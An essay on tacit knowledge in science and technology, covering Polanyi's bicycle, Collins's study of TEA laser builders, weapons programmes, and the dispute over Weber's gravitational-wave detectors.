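# Tacit knowledge in copying complex technologies, from lasers and nuclear weapons to large AI models

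## Tacit knowledge and how copying reveals it

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not put into words, diagrams or code, and perhaps cannot. They usually acquire it by practice or by working beside someone who already has it. It matters most when one group tries to make what another has made, such as a laser, a delicate measurement, an atomic bomb or a large AI model. The copiers may have the published papers, the drawings and even a finished specimen, and still fail to get theirs to work. Some of these failures come from missing tacit knowledge and some from more ordinary causes, such as a shortage of money. Telling them apart takes close study of particular cases.

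Most of those case studies come from science and technology studies, where sociologists, historians and anthropologists examine how scientists and engineers work. Many researchers in the field think scientific knowledge is more local and more tied to particular people than the older picture of science as universal and steadily accumulating suggests.

### Polanyi's bicycle

The idea comes from the physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who set it out at length in his book *Personal Knowledge* (1958). "There are things that we know but cannot tell," wrote Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*. His usual example was riding a bicycle. People who ride well may have no idea how they keep their balance, or quite a wrong idea, and ride on regardless. The principle itself is simple enough to state. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gave it as a rule: a rider who tips to one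 side must steer into a curve on that side, with a radius r that varies as

r ∝ v² / α

where v is the speed and α the angle of tilt. At twice the speed, the same tilt calls for a curve four times as wide. A beginner can learn this by heart and will still fall off.

Polanyi's explanation rests on two kinds of awareness. Riders have focal awareness of the ride as a whole and subsidiary awareness of the many small muscular acts it relies on, which they notice only through the result. Polanyi argued that nobody can be aware of the same thing in both ways at once. Pianists who concentrate on their fingers, for example, can become unable to play. He granted that a motion study may help in training by picking out some of the acts that make up a skill. But the pupil still has to discover the knack of combining them, and a teacher can prompt that discovery but cannot put the knack into words.

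From this Polanyi concluded more broadly that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". Someone who memorises a driving manual without ever having seen a car must still work out at the wheel what the words refer to. The sociologist Harry Collins, who has applied Polanyi's idea to the study of science, thinks this makes a simple point seem mysterious. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he would say only that marks on a page need interpreting before they mean anything. On either view, a document conveys most to readers whose training resembles the writer's, because they can fill in what it omits.

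### "Has not been written" and "cannot be written"

Collins's first paper, published in 1974, followed scientists who were learning to build a new kind of laser. A referee told him that he was writing about tacit knowledge, a term he had never heard. He cared about how know-how moves between groups and very little about individual insight, and his definition reflects that. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) defines tacit knowledge as knowledge or ability that scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot set out, or have not set out, in formulae, diagrams or verbal instructions.

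Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi defined explicit and tacit knowledge in a 1995 article on nuclear weapons, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They described explicit knowledge as information or instructions that can be put into words or symbols, and therefore stored, copied and transferred by impersonal means such as documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge, in their definition, has not been completely put into words or symbols, and perhaps cannot be, so it cannot all be transferred by impersonal means.

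Both definitions conflate knowledge that nobody has written down with knowledge that nobody can write down. Someone may be able to write down the first kind in an afternoon. The claim that knowledge can't be written down needs much stronger evidence, because it is about the limits of language or of people.

Iran's uranium-enrichment programme once lacked a piece of tacit knowledge that could easily have been written down. According to Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, the Iranians had all the materials they needed to make centrifuges, but a significant number of the machines went out of balance and destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually traced the fault to the technicians, who were assembling the machines with bare hands. A centrifuge turns at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute, so fast that a single drop of sweat is enough to wreck it. The Iranians lost machines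 and probably some weeks finding this out by trial and error. Carrigan treats the case as one of tacit knowledge, which it was in the sense that the Iranians had plenty of written information but this was not in it. Yet an instruction to wear fabric gloves would have supplied what was missing, whereas no instruction of any length would teach a beginner to ride a bicycle.

Even "cannot" is ambiguous, and *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins, asks whether it means that people cannot say everything they know at any one time or that nobody could ever say some of it. Empirical researchers have not always distinguished such meanings. In *Tacit knowledge*, Gourlay found eight different uses of the phrase in their studies and argues that some cover knowledge that people held explicitly.

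### Five kinds, then three

In a 2001 article, Collins sorts tacit knowledge by why it stays unwritten. In his main case, physicists in Glasgow learned from colleagues in Moscow how to measure how long a sapphire crystal rings.

Concealed knowledge is what the originators leave out, either to protect their methods or because journals have no room for it. For example, a published report is unlikely to mention how good a vacuum the experimenters used for their trial runs. Mismatched salience occurs when two groups focus on different variables in a difficult experiment, where an indefinite number might matter. The expert then doesn't realise that the newcomer needs to be told something the newcomer doesn't know to ask about. The Glasgow group, for instance, had hung its crystals on long suspensions, and saw the advantage of very short ones only when a Moscow physicist came to work with the group.

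People pass on ostensive knowledge by pointing, demonstrating or feeling when words and pictures can't convey it. For example, the thread that held the sapphire needed greasing, and no words describe exactly how much. Unrecognized knowledge passes without either party noticing. Some early builders of the laser copied a short electrical lead from existing designs without knowing that their lasers needed it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that if nobody knew the lead mattered, it is hard to see why this counts as knowledge. The objection is fair as philosophy, but it changes little for copiers, who get the short lead by duplicating the whole device and may miss it if they work from a description that omits it.

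The fifth kind is uncognized knowledge, such as the ability to form acceptable sentences in one's native language without knowing how. Some people think science will one day explain such abilities, while others think they are uncognizable, meaning that no study of the brain will ever explain them. Collins did not address this dispute. He saw no uncognized knowledge pass between Moscow and Glasgow, since both groups already shared the broad language of science.

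In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) regrouped tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to how strongly it resists being made explicit. Relational tacit knowledge resists weakly. It stays tacit because someone is keeping it secret or nobody has thought to mention it, and with some effort people could write it down, at least a bit at a time. Somatic tacit knowledge resists moderately. It covers things people can do with their bodies but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge resists strongly because it belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it by living there. Collins's main example is the rules of language, and another is riding a bicycle in traffic. He sees no way to make collective tacit knowledge explicit by small steps from present knowledge, but allows that some genius may find one tomorrow.

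Collins also admits that his earlier writings confused the three kinds of tacit knowledge. He explains that they usually occur together and feel the same to the learner, who in each case has to spend time with somebody who knows. A group that gets a machine working only after a visit therefore cannot tell from that alone whether it learned something that nobody could write down or something that nobody had bothered to write down. Collins now thinks that much of what the laser builders lacked was merely relational knowledge, which could have been written down.

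Critics have challenged both of the stronger kinds of tacit knowledge, somatic and collective. Collins treats somatic knowledge as explicable in principle, partly because a robot with fast enough reactions might ride a bicycle by Polanyi's formula. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions how such a robot could make a human cyclist's knowledge any less tacit. That objection seems right, but the robot could remove the need for a human cyclist, and a would-be copier may care more about that. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* argues that the collective kind rests on an old philosophical confusion between claims of logical necessity and factual claims about groups, and that a fully social account of how people understand one another would explain as much without the "collective" part.

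### How a difficult procedure becomes routine

A procedure that depends on tacit knowledge, and that only a few people can perform, can still become routine. Collins describes four ways this happens. First, through social contact, people learn concealed tricks and what to look at. Second, as science advances, researchers discover why some unnoticed habit mattered and can then pass it on without meeting anyone. Third, know-how can spread from person to person while remaining tacit, until a whole community has it even though no member could put it into words. Fourth, somebody builds a mechanical or "turnkey" device that does the job for users who lack the skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi use the term "black boxes" in much the same sense, and their plainest example is the digital computer, which took over calculations that people once had to do slowly by hand.

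The four routes differ in how long their results last. A widely stored text outlasts the people who wrote it, barring social catastrophe. Skills decay without practice, so know-how that has spread only by personal contact lasts as long as its community keeps training newcomers. A turnkey device lets its users do without the skill, but they depend on whoever can build the next one.

### Two ways of inferring that tacit knowledge is there

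Tacit knowledge leaves no document to inspect, so researchers have to infer it. One method is to ask experts how they reach their judgments. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, many of whom insisted that design required judgment that no equation or computer program contained. Such people are well placed to know what written procedures leave out, but they are also interested parties. MacKenzie and Spinardi advise treating their testimony with caution, because some of it was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and some might have been the self-justification of an elite whose occupation was under threat. As a check, they looked at people with less to gain. Neither the minority of laboratory members who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists, who might have liked to argue that their programs were enough,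 denied the role of tacit knowledge.

Any expert can also be wrong about how their own skill works, just as cyclists can be entirely wrong about how they balance. Experts' testimony is therefore fair evidence that they rely on something unwritten, but much weaker evidence of what it is.

The other method is to look at who succeeds in copying and who fails. If documents held everything needed, a competent group with the documents and materials should succeed fairly easily, even without having met the originators. If tacit knowledge matters, groups with personal contact should do better. Groups without it must rediscover what the originators knew, and MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason in principle why this should be easier the second time. What these groups build may also differ from the original, even when they intend to duplicate it. In Collins's laser study, the classic example, no scientist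 succeeded from written sources alone.

But copying fails for many reasons. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists what a country needs for a nuclear weapon besides the will, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, computing power, money, a test site, and institutions able to manage a very large construction project. From outside, a shortage of any of these can look like a lack of skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this problem with their own evidence. Almost every weapons programme had to produce its fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction) as well as design a bomb, so nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. Programmes also differed in urgency, equipment and resources, and MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to estimate how long design takes. The missing knowledge could even be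 explicit knowledge from a neighbouring discipline, such as metallurgy.

Collins's 2001 definition counts a trick that the originators deliberately withhold as tacit knowledge. A copying attempt that fails because of secrecy is therefore a failure of tacit knowledge, even though it doesn't show that any of the knowledge was hard to put into words.

Successes are also hard to interpret. A group that succeeds without contact may have needed no tacit knowledge, may have reinvented it at great expense, or may have brought it from related work, such as civilian nuclear power in MacKenzie and Spinardi's discussion of bombs. Success itself is easy to judge with a laser, which either produces a beam or does not. When a measurement is disputed, Collins and Evans argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, judging success also draws on tacit knowledge, because scientists must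 assess one another's skill and trustworthiness. In *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, Pinch (2013) sees a tension in Collins's work between treating tacit knowledge as a real thing that people either have or lack and treating the outcome of an experiment as something that scientists settle among themselves. He also questions the conclusions Collins draws from some of his examples.

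These explanations are easiest to tell apart when a group that already has the papers, materials and money fails, then succeeds after a visit. Even then, the visitor may bring materials as well as know-how. For example, the Moscow physicist who came to Glasgow also supplied silk thread and a fresh piece of sapphire.

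## The TEA laser: learning to build it from people

In *The TEA Set*, his first study of tacit knowledge, Collins (1974) followed a new laser as it spread from Canada to Britain. He worked out which laboratories had learned from which, and what had passed between them when a laser finally worked.

### Getting an even discharge

In a carbon dioxide laser, an electric current passes through the gas and raises its molecules to a higher energy, a step called pumping. The molecules then release that energy as a beam of infrared light. More gas in the same space can produce a more powerful beam, so in the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to run gas lasers at higher pressure.

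The difficulty was the current, which spreads out and pumps the gas evenly at very low pressure but usually collapses into an arc above a few torr. An arc is a thin channel, like a small lightning stroke, that leaves most of the gas unpumped. Ordinary air pressure is about 760 torr, and at the start of 1970 the highest operating pressure anyone had announced was about half that.

The transversely excited atmospheric-pressure laser, or TEA laser, avoids the arc by using pulses of current too short for one to build up. The current runs across the laser instead of along it (hence "transversely"), so it has only a narrow gap to cross and a manageable voltage is enough. The early version was called the "pin-bar" laser, after the shape of its electrodes. In the later "double discharge" version, a preliminary discharge ionises the gas (knocks electrons loose from its molecules) to prepare it for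 the main pulse.

A Canadian defence research laboratory, which Collins calls "Origin", had a TEA laser running early in 1968 and a more sophisticated one by that autumn. Both stayed classified until early 1970, when Origin announced the device. The laser was neither large nor expensive. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and much of it, such as oscilloscopes and detectors, was standard in any laser laboratory. Someone who had already built a pin-bar laser could build another in a few days, though a double-discharge laser might take several weeks because of the machining. Shortages of money or materials therefore explain little in this case.

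The inventors did not fully understand what they had made. They had worked by trial and error, despite written and spoken assurances that the principle could not work. They arrived at the double discharge while trying to improve the pin-bar laser. They replaced the pins with fins, which worked poorly, guessed that the electric field was too uniform, and put trigger wires near the fins to disturb it. This improved the discharge, but not for the reason they expected. One scientist told Collins of having four mutually contradictory theories of how these lasers worked.

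### Seven British laboratories

In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to. He used snowball sampling, asking at each laboratory for the names of others. As a check, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looked through research grant applications and searched for papers citing the original work. The questionnaire turned up three laboratories, the grant applications four and the citation search one, all of which he already had. The sample was small, but it probably included nearly everyone in Britain who was building the laser at the time.

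Five of the seven were university departments and two were government laboratories. Collins interviewed members of each, usually with a tour of the apparatus and much technical discussion. He later did the same at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. The events were recent enough for people to remember, and he could compare their accounts with visible differences between their lasers.

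Fetz and Collins (2018), in *Cracking the Crystal in STS*, trace the study to Collins's master's dissertation at the University of Essex, for which he had planned to map how information spread among the builders. He already thought that learning to build a laser was more like learning a language than receiving separate pieces of information. Someone with that view will look for evidence of socialisation, so it helps that his measure of success left little room for interpretation.

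Success meant building a laser that worked. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that a TEA laser's beam was strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke. The builders and the sociologist could therefore agree on who had succeeded.

But a group whose laser fired, and so passed Collins's test, could still have much to learn before it could use the beam in other experiments. Three of the seven laboratories wanted a laser mainly for that purpose. Maggs, who was designing one at Essex in 1974, recalls in *A high stability TEA CO2 laser system* that the lasers of the time produced pulses whose peak power and shape changed substantially from one to the next. The discharge also gave off an enormous amount of radio noise, and many systems managed only one or two pulses a second. One of Collins's respondents said that laboratories did not normally demonstrate their big lasers because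 they worked perhaps one day in five.

### What the papers conveyed, and what the visits did

Most of the British scientists first heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. A journal had rejected Origin's first article as not particularly interesting, and no article appeared in the formal literature until that June. About thirteen papers a quarter then cited the June article. Nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried.

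Apart from Origin, all the laboratories Collins studied had learned from one that already had a working laser, by visiting, telephoning, or sending or receiving staff. He drew the main transfers as a network of twelve links, four of which involved somebody moving for a long period, for example on a fellowship or a student placement. The others relied on shorter contacts, and a single visit was often not enough. A group would visit, build a laser that failed, and then visit or telephone again. The number of rounds depended partly on how much the group already knew about related equipment.

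People mostly learned from laboratories where they already had a connection. Six of the twelve links followed earlier exchanges about other matters, such as electronics or other kinds of laser. Five more depended on direct or indirect acquaintance. In one case, a member of the laboratory seeking help had been best man at the wedding of someone at the source laboratory. Only one link began with just a letter, and it seemed likely to break until student placements strengthened it.

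The people who taught successfully had all built a working laser. Two respondents described attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both attempts failed. These failures are evidence against a simpler explanation of the whole pattern, that a visit merely delivers information faster and more fully than a journal does. If that were true, a well-informed go-between should have been nearly as good as a builder. But these are only two cases, and Collins does not say what the particulars were.

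Collins later argued more carefully, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, that know-how must be explicit if it can pass through a go-between. Know-how that can't may still be explicit, because personal contact helps people learn explicit things too.

### What the teachers did not know

The clearest evidence comes from particular components, such as the electrodes in one model of double-discharge laser, which had a curved shape known as a Rogowski profile. The source laboratory supplied the equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. One British laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another had meanwhile filed them roughly to shape using templates, and an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both versions worked perfectly well. Collins estimates that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months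 and £2,000 by talking to each other.

The laboratory that failed had the explicit knowledge, in the form of equations, but did not know how closely it had to follow them. The missing knowledge could have been put into words, in a single sentence saying that a rough copy would do. But the source laboratory could not have written that sentence while it believed that accuracy mattered.

Inductance, the tendency of a circuit to oppose changes in its current, caused a similar problem. Too much of it slows the pulse and gives an arc time to form. A scientist at Origin looked at a laser that another laboratory had built and realised that it worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought quite insignificant. He said that only previous experience had enabled him to see this. A less experienced visitor could have missed this even after examining the laser closely with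 hosts who hid nothing.

One British group, which started too late to be included in Collins's sample, built what seemed to be an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere. The copy did not work, nobody in the group could explain why, and they gave up. Presumably the two lasers differed in some way that nobody had thought to compare.

### What they kept back

Some of the gaps were deliberate. Collins has no doubt that at least the early articles were meant to do little more than establish priority, and some respondents thought these articles would have misled a builder more than helped one. A member of Origin told him that a published article always gives enough to prove that its authors have done something, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

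Nobody reported an outright refusal, and nearly every laboratory described itself as open to visitors. But some hosts showed only part of the apparatus. Others answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing, which kept information from visitors who didn't know what to ask. Scientists admitted to these practices only after Collins questioned them in technical detail.

Collins puts most of the secrecy down to competition. His British sample consisted of a government defence laboratory, which he calls Grimbledon, and six others. In eight of the fifteen possible pairs among those six, the two laboratories did not know of each other's work on the laser. But ignorance was not the main obstacle, because the laboratories arranged no new contacts when Collins told them the names. He later deliberately told one laboratory about another's usable progress, and that had no effect either. The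 smaller laboratories were afraid that larger ones would pick up their ideas and move faster. Grimbledon was far enough ahead to have little to fear, and it became the main source of help for the rest.

Such secrecy makes the failure of the written sources weaker evidence of tacit knowledge. Collins's accounts differ on how much those sources left out. In 2021 he told Physics Today that the journals had contained very good information about how to build the laser, which would make the failures look like strong evidence. In his 1974 article, written while he was still interviewing the builders, he had a much lower opinion of the early papers, and that article is the better guide. The electrode and transformer cases do not depend on the quality of the journals, because in both, the people with a working laser were mistaken about or unaware of what made it work.

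### Harrison's two lasers

Collins later worked alongside one builder, Bob Harrison, and they published a paper about it in 1975. Collins (1985) made copying the TEA laser one of the three case studies in *Changing Order*.

When Harrison began his first TEA laser, he already knew that the leads from the top capacitors (which store the charge for the pulse) to the top electrode had to be short. He made them what he considered short, and the laser did not work. The capacitors were large and heavy, so the natural place for them was on the bench. Collins describes how Harrison eventually mounted them upside down above the bench in a strong steel frame, so that their terminals could sit very close to the electrode. This finally made the leads short by the standards of people who built TEA lasers. A circuit diagram would not have helped, because it shows which parts are connected but not how far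 apart they should be.

Builders later understood that the leads mattered because of their inductance, and the accepted rule became that they must be no more than 8 inches (20 cm) long. Unlike the builders who copied short leads without noticing them, Harrison knew the leads should be short but still could not apply the rule, because "short" had a definite meaning only for people who had seen how much trouble others took to keep them short. Once the rule gave a maximum length, a reader could follow it without having met any of those people.

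Harrison again had difficulty when he built a second laser, even though his first one worked. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* calls this a clear case of normal science, meaning routine work in which nobody questions the aim or the theory. His difficulty is hard to explain by secrecy or a lack of contact with a successful builder, because he had built the first laser himself. Most likely, that laser worked partly because of features he had not identified and so could not deliberately reproduce. He did at least have a working laser to compare with the new one. This is one builder's experience, but it suggests that builders lacked some understanding of the device itself, as well as knowledge held by other laboratories.

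### Was contact necessary?

In *Changing Order*, Collins observes that nobody succeeded with written information alone, and concludes that everyone who copied the laser got a crucial part of the knowledge from personal contact. The observation holds for the people he interviewed, but the conclusion goes further than the observation supports. Laboratories that got stuck telephoned or visited someone, so a group that might have solved its problem unaided after another few months would appear in the study as one that had learned by contact.

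Some evidence suggests this could have happened. Grimbledon and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin in building a double-discharge laser. Collins mentions them when granting that a laboratory might reinvent the device without even consulting the literature. The simpler pin-bar design had apparently not occurred to either group, so reinvention would not have meant retracing Origin's steps. For experienced laser laboratories, then, contact may have done more to save time than to make building the laser possible. How much time it saved is unknown, because the study had no comparison group of equally capable builders working alone.

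Contact with successful builders was not enough either. Collins told Fetz that he had been lucky to get "a very clean result", in which the people with working lasers had spent time with other successful builders and the people whose lasers didn't work had not. His 1974 article is less clear-cut, reporting that attempts after a visit often failed and that groups had to go back for more help.

How far the result applies to other sciences is also uncertain. Collins thought the field he studied was "probably untypically suitable" for illustrating his thesis. It was so new that few of the scientists could have picked up its tacit knowledge as students, and much of that knowledge was embodied in apparatus that he could see. In an older field, newcomers might depend on just as much tacit knowledge without anyone noticing, because they would all have acquired it in training. *Replication after Collins*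 (2025), an ethnography of replication in psychology, reports that repeating a study makes researchers reflect on the skill, experience, judgment and feeling involved. That supports Collins's broader view of science as a craft, though it does not test whether a psychologist needs to meet the original experimenter.

By the time Collins's article appeared, the written sources were improving. A recent paper in the *Review of Scientific Instruments* gave instructions for a double-discharge laser, with scale drawings, electrical layouts, photographs, manufacturers' part numbers and directions for making a tool for the difficult machining. Even with all this detail, one American university laboratory that decided to build from the paper began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. The British laboratory with its Rogowski equations had failed on the same point,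 how accurate the parts needed to be. After the call, the American laboratory chose to have the electrodes made in graphite instead of aluminium and to contract the work out. Collins went to press before he knew whether the laser worked.

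## Weber's gravitational-wave detectors: disagreement over what counts as success

Physicists who tried to repeat Joseph Weber's detection of gravitational waves could not tell at once whether their detectors worked, as builders of a TEA laser could, because nobody knew how often a good detector should register a wave. Collins held eight interviews with scientists in the dispute in 1972 and fourteen more in 1975–76 (Collins, 2016, *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*).

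### Two bars and a count of coincidences

General relativity predicts that accelerating masses give off gravitational waves, which slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. Weber, at the University of Maryland, hoped to detect them with an aluminium cylinder weighing over a ton, which he hung in a vacuum tank on mountings that kept out vibration. *The Search for Gravitational Waves* describes how he fixed piezoelectric sensors around the cylinder's middle to turn tiny movements of the metal into electrical signals. The cylinder's natural frequency was about 1,660 cycles a second, and a strong enough wave near that frequency would change how it was vibrating.

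A bar at room temperature vibrates slightly from its own heat, so its record shows peaks even when no wave passes. Weber therefore set up a second bar about 1,000 km away, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and counted the peaks that occurred in both at once. To estimate how many matched by chance, he shifted one record in time against the other and counted again, since a real wave would not produce matches between records that were out of step. His evidence was the number of matches at zero delay beyond those expected by chance. Physicists still estimate chance matches in much the same way, according to *Gravity's Ghost*, one of Collins's later books.

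In 1969 Weber announced that his two widely separated bar detectors had registered simultaneous signals, which he attributed to gravitational waves. He also reported more events when the bars faced a particular part of the sky. This pattern followed the stars rather than the Sun, so traffic and other daily disturbances could not easily explain it. James Levine, who worked on a rival detector at IBM, later wrote that this pattern did the most to persuade him and others to try to repeat the result, as Franklin and Collins (2016) note in *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement*.

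The main reason for doubt was that Weber reported far too many events. In *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, an essay carried by Nautilus, the physicist turned historian and philosopher of science Allan Franklin puts the rate at 1,000 times what calculations from general relativity suggested. A bar absorbs only a minute fraction of a wave's energy, so each event implied an enormous release of energy at the source, and by 1973 Weber was reporting several events a day.

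Weber suggested that a wave might release energy already stored in the metal bar, which would let the detector pick up weaker waves. Ronald Drever and colleagues tested this in 1973. For two months they fed their own bar pulses that were too small to detect, and none became detectable.

### The attempts to repeat it

At IBM, Richard Garwin and Levine ran a bar tuned to 1,695 cycles a second and saw no signals in 18 days, as Physics Today reported in *No gravity‐wave confirmation by the new experiments* (1973). At Bell Labs, Anthony Tyson saw none in three months at 710 cycles a second. Garwin and Levine did not at first say outright that Weber was wrong. In *Single gravity-wave detector results contrasted with previous coincidence Detections* (1973), they left open the possibility that waves like those Weber reported had been arriving in 1969–70 but had since become fewer and weaker.

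Weber gave his own explanation in a December 1974 exchange with Garwin, which Physics Today printed as *Detection of gravity waves challenged*. The first IBM bar had a tenth of the mass of his smallest working detector, and he thought Garwin had overlooked the importance of controlling its temperature. He ranked IBM's two detectors as the least sensitive of the nine then operating. He also claimed support from a joint Munich–Frascati experiment, which used two bars of the same mass as his and similar instruments. But that experiment's final result, which Kafka and Schnupp published in 1978, was negative. They described their apparatus as the closest of all to Weber's.

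About ten groups tried to repeat Weber's result after 1969 and none confirmed it, according to *The Past, Present and Future of the Resonant-Mass Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2010). Franklin bases his case on six negative experiments that physicists had to weigh against Weber's claims. Collins points out that other physicists in the field had criticised all but one of the six.

### The experimenter's regress

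Collins's argument about this case runs as follows:

1. To find out whether detectable gravitational waves are reaching the Earth, physicists must build a good detector and look.
2. A good detector is one that gives the correct result.
3. The correct result is a signal if detectable waves are arriving, and no signal if they are not.
4. Whether they are arriving is what the physicists wanted to find out in the first place.

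Tacit knowledge makes this circle hard to escape. If a written procedure contained everything needed to build a good detector, physicists could judge a detector by checking that its builders had followed the procedure. But building one takes skill, which physicists can judge only by the results. A group that saw nothing might have built a poor detector, or there might have been nothing to see. Collins writes that nobody doubted the laser ought to work, so failure always counted against the builder. Collins and Evans argue that when a dispute like Weber's ends, scientists simultaneously settle which theory is correct, which experiments to rely on and who has the necessary skill.

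In *Son of Seven Sexes*, Collins (1981) argues that each negative result could have meant "no waves" or "not enough skill". Around 1975, physicists began to publish these results as firm evidence against Weber. Garwin did so first, and his forthright statements seemed to prompt the others. He wrote in *Physics Today*, for example, that Weber's group had published "no credible evidence at all".

Garwin's own experiment may have mattered less than this suggests. Franklin and Collins note that in the 56-page published record of a June 1974 panel on gravitational waves, Tyson's discussion of the experiment takes up about a quarter of a page. Garwin's criticisms of Weber's data seem to have mattered more, and most of Franklin's reply to Collins draws on them.

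### Franklin's reply

Franklin answered Collins in a 1994 article, *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, and summarised his case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998). He argues that physicists used ordinary good reasons to escape the regress.

Calibration was one way for physicists to compare detectors without first agreeing about gravitational waves. Weber's critics put artificial pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. Weber could not detect such pulses in his own bars, and neither could the critics when they used his method of analysis.

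Weber and his critics also disagreed about how to analyze the data. The critics used a linear algorithm to pick out events, and Weber admitted that it was better at finding short pulses, the kind most physicists expected. He preferred a nonlinear algorithm, in which one large disturbance could cross the threshold several times and so produce several coincidences. He thought this helped real signals stand out, and concluded that the waves must come in longer pulses than his critics supposed. Levine objected that the repeated crossings multiplied noise in the same proportion. The critics also ran Weber's algorithm on their own data and searched specifically for long pulses, but still found nothing.

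David Douglass of the University of Rochester found an error in Weber's computer program, which divided each record into 1,000 slots of a tenth of a second. If one bar had a peak in the first or last slot, the program counted it as coinciding with the next peak from the other bar, whenever that came. According to Garwin, this error alone had created nearly all the "real" coincidences on a four-day tape from June 1973. Weber's group corrected the program within a week. Weber replied that the corrected tape still gave eight events a day, and that two of the laboratories checking it had made larger errors. Although all the groups had the same tape, by his account they took fourteen months to reach reasonable agreement about it.

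The time-zone mistake was worse. In *Gravitational Radiation Detector Magnetic Tapes from Rochester and Maryland*, Lee and Weber compared a week of Weber's data from August 1973 with data from Douglass's detector. They found 391 coincidences, of which they attributed 338 to chance. This appears to be the excess that Garwin later criticised. Weber's group assumed that both detectors kept the same time, but one was on Eastern Daylight Time and the other on Greenwich Mean Time. The "coincident" peaks were about four hours apart, whereas a wave travelling at the speed of light would pass between the two sites in a few thousandths of a second. Weber answered that he had never claimed this as a positive result, and that the excess grew after his group made all the known corrections.

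A wrong clock setting should have destroyed any real signal. Weber's group found an excess anyway, which suggests that it could find one in noise. Levine showed how easily this might happen. He generated two streams of random numbers, cut them into 40 segments, and for each segment chose whichever of nine combinations of thresholds gave the most coincidences at zero delay. This produced an excess of 258 over a chance level of 1,811, or about six standard deviations, which physicists would normally consider overwhelming. Garwin, who published the result in his 1974 letter, called it an extreme example, and the result does not prove that Weber chose his thresholds this way.

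### What each side establishes

Collins replies that calibration need not end the regress. Weber, he says, could have rejected the test by arguing that an artificial pulse does not act on a bar as a gravitational wave does, and could then have defended his claim for longer. Collins also says that Franklin misreads him, and denies arguing that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication was impossible.

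Collins is right about the logic, but to escape, Weber would have needed waves that moved his bars without moving his critics' bars, and that also behaved unlike every artificial pulse. The program error and the time-zone mistake lie outside the regress. They were in explicit material that other laboratories could copy, so anyone with the tape, the program and the clock settings could find them without knowing whether gravitational waves existed or how skilled Weber was with a bar.

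Those mistakes discredited some of Weber's data, but they could not show that anyone else's detector was good enough. To judge that, physicists relied on calibration and on agreement among several groups, and they had to decide how much doubt about those groups to tolerate. Franklin shows convincingly that they decided reasonably. Collins's evidence, and some of Franklin's, supports the weaker claim that the results did not force their decision. In 1976 Weber published data in which his excess persisted over a range of thresholds. These data were directly relevant to the charge of selection, but Franklin found that nobody tried to answer them, and he concludes that Weber had by then lost all credibility on the subject.

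Franklin and Collins have since narrowed their disagreement. In their 2016 paper, they agree that the acceptance of scientific results has some social component, but they still disagree about method and about what particular physicists intended. Franklin works mainly from publications and Collins from interviews, so Collins was likely to hear more of the hesitation that physicists leave out of print.

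### The detection in 2015

Later instruments gave much stronger evidence against Weber. Laser interferometers, which use light to measure tiny changes in distance, became far more sensitive than any bar and found no events of the size he had claimed, as *Terrestrial Laser Interferometers* (2021) reports. In September 2015 LIGO's two detectors, in Louisiana and Washington state, picked up a signal from two merging black holes. The collaboration published it the following February as the first direct observation of gravitational waves.

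Collins followed the discovery through the collaboration's emails and conference calls. In a review of Collins's book *Gravity's Kiss*, Foust writes that even the scientists analysing the event had little doubt about it. Collins describes acceptance as spreading from the discoverers to other scientists and then to the public, in what FBK Magazine calls "social ripples". No outside group had a detector that could check the signal, so other scientists and the public had to trust the discoverers.

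Physicists had good reason to accept the 2015 signal, because it looked like something general relativity predicted, whereas Weber's events were a thousand times too frequent. But this means they again judged a detector partly by whether it gave the expected result. This circularity caused little trouble in 2015 because nearly everyone expected the same answer.

Collins thinks physicists also need to know whom to take seriously, which they learn by mixing with one another. In 1996 Weber published a paper linking his old events to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked around the field and found that he was the only person who had read it, though to an outsider the paper looked like a potential Nobel-winning discovery. By 2015 Collins was losing this sense of whom to take seriously. Of the 45 people whose emails he saved from the first two days after the signal, he roughly knew only 20, and often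 could not tell how seriously to take the others.

Collins's technical understanding had lasted better. In a test he organised, gravitational-wave physicists marked anonymous answers to eight questions about their field, with a maximum score of 32. He scored 25, while three physicists in the field averaged 27 and three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department averaged 19. The test was very small, but it suggests that physics training is a poor substitute for regular contact with the specialists.

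### Agreeing on success in advance

Psychologists now try to avoid disputes like Weber's by preregistration, recording their methods and criteria for success before they collect data. *Replication after Collins*, by Jonna Brenninkmeijer and colleagues, followed sixteen Dutch replication projects and found researchers who recognised the regress, though they had probably never read Collins. One explained that a failed replication could mean that her team had done something differently or that the original result was a fluke.

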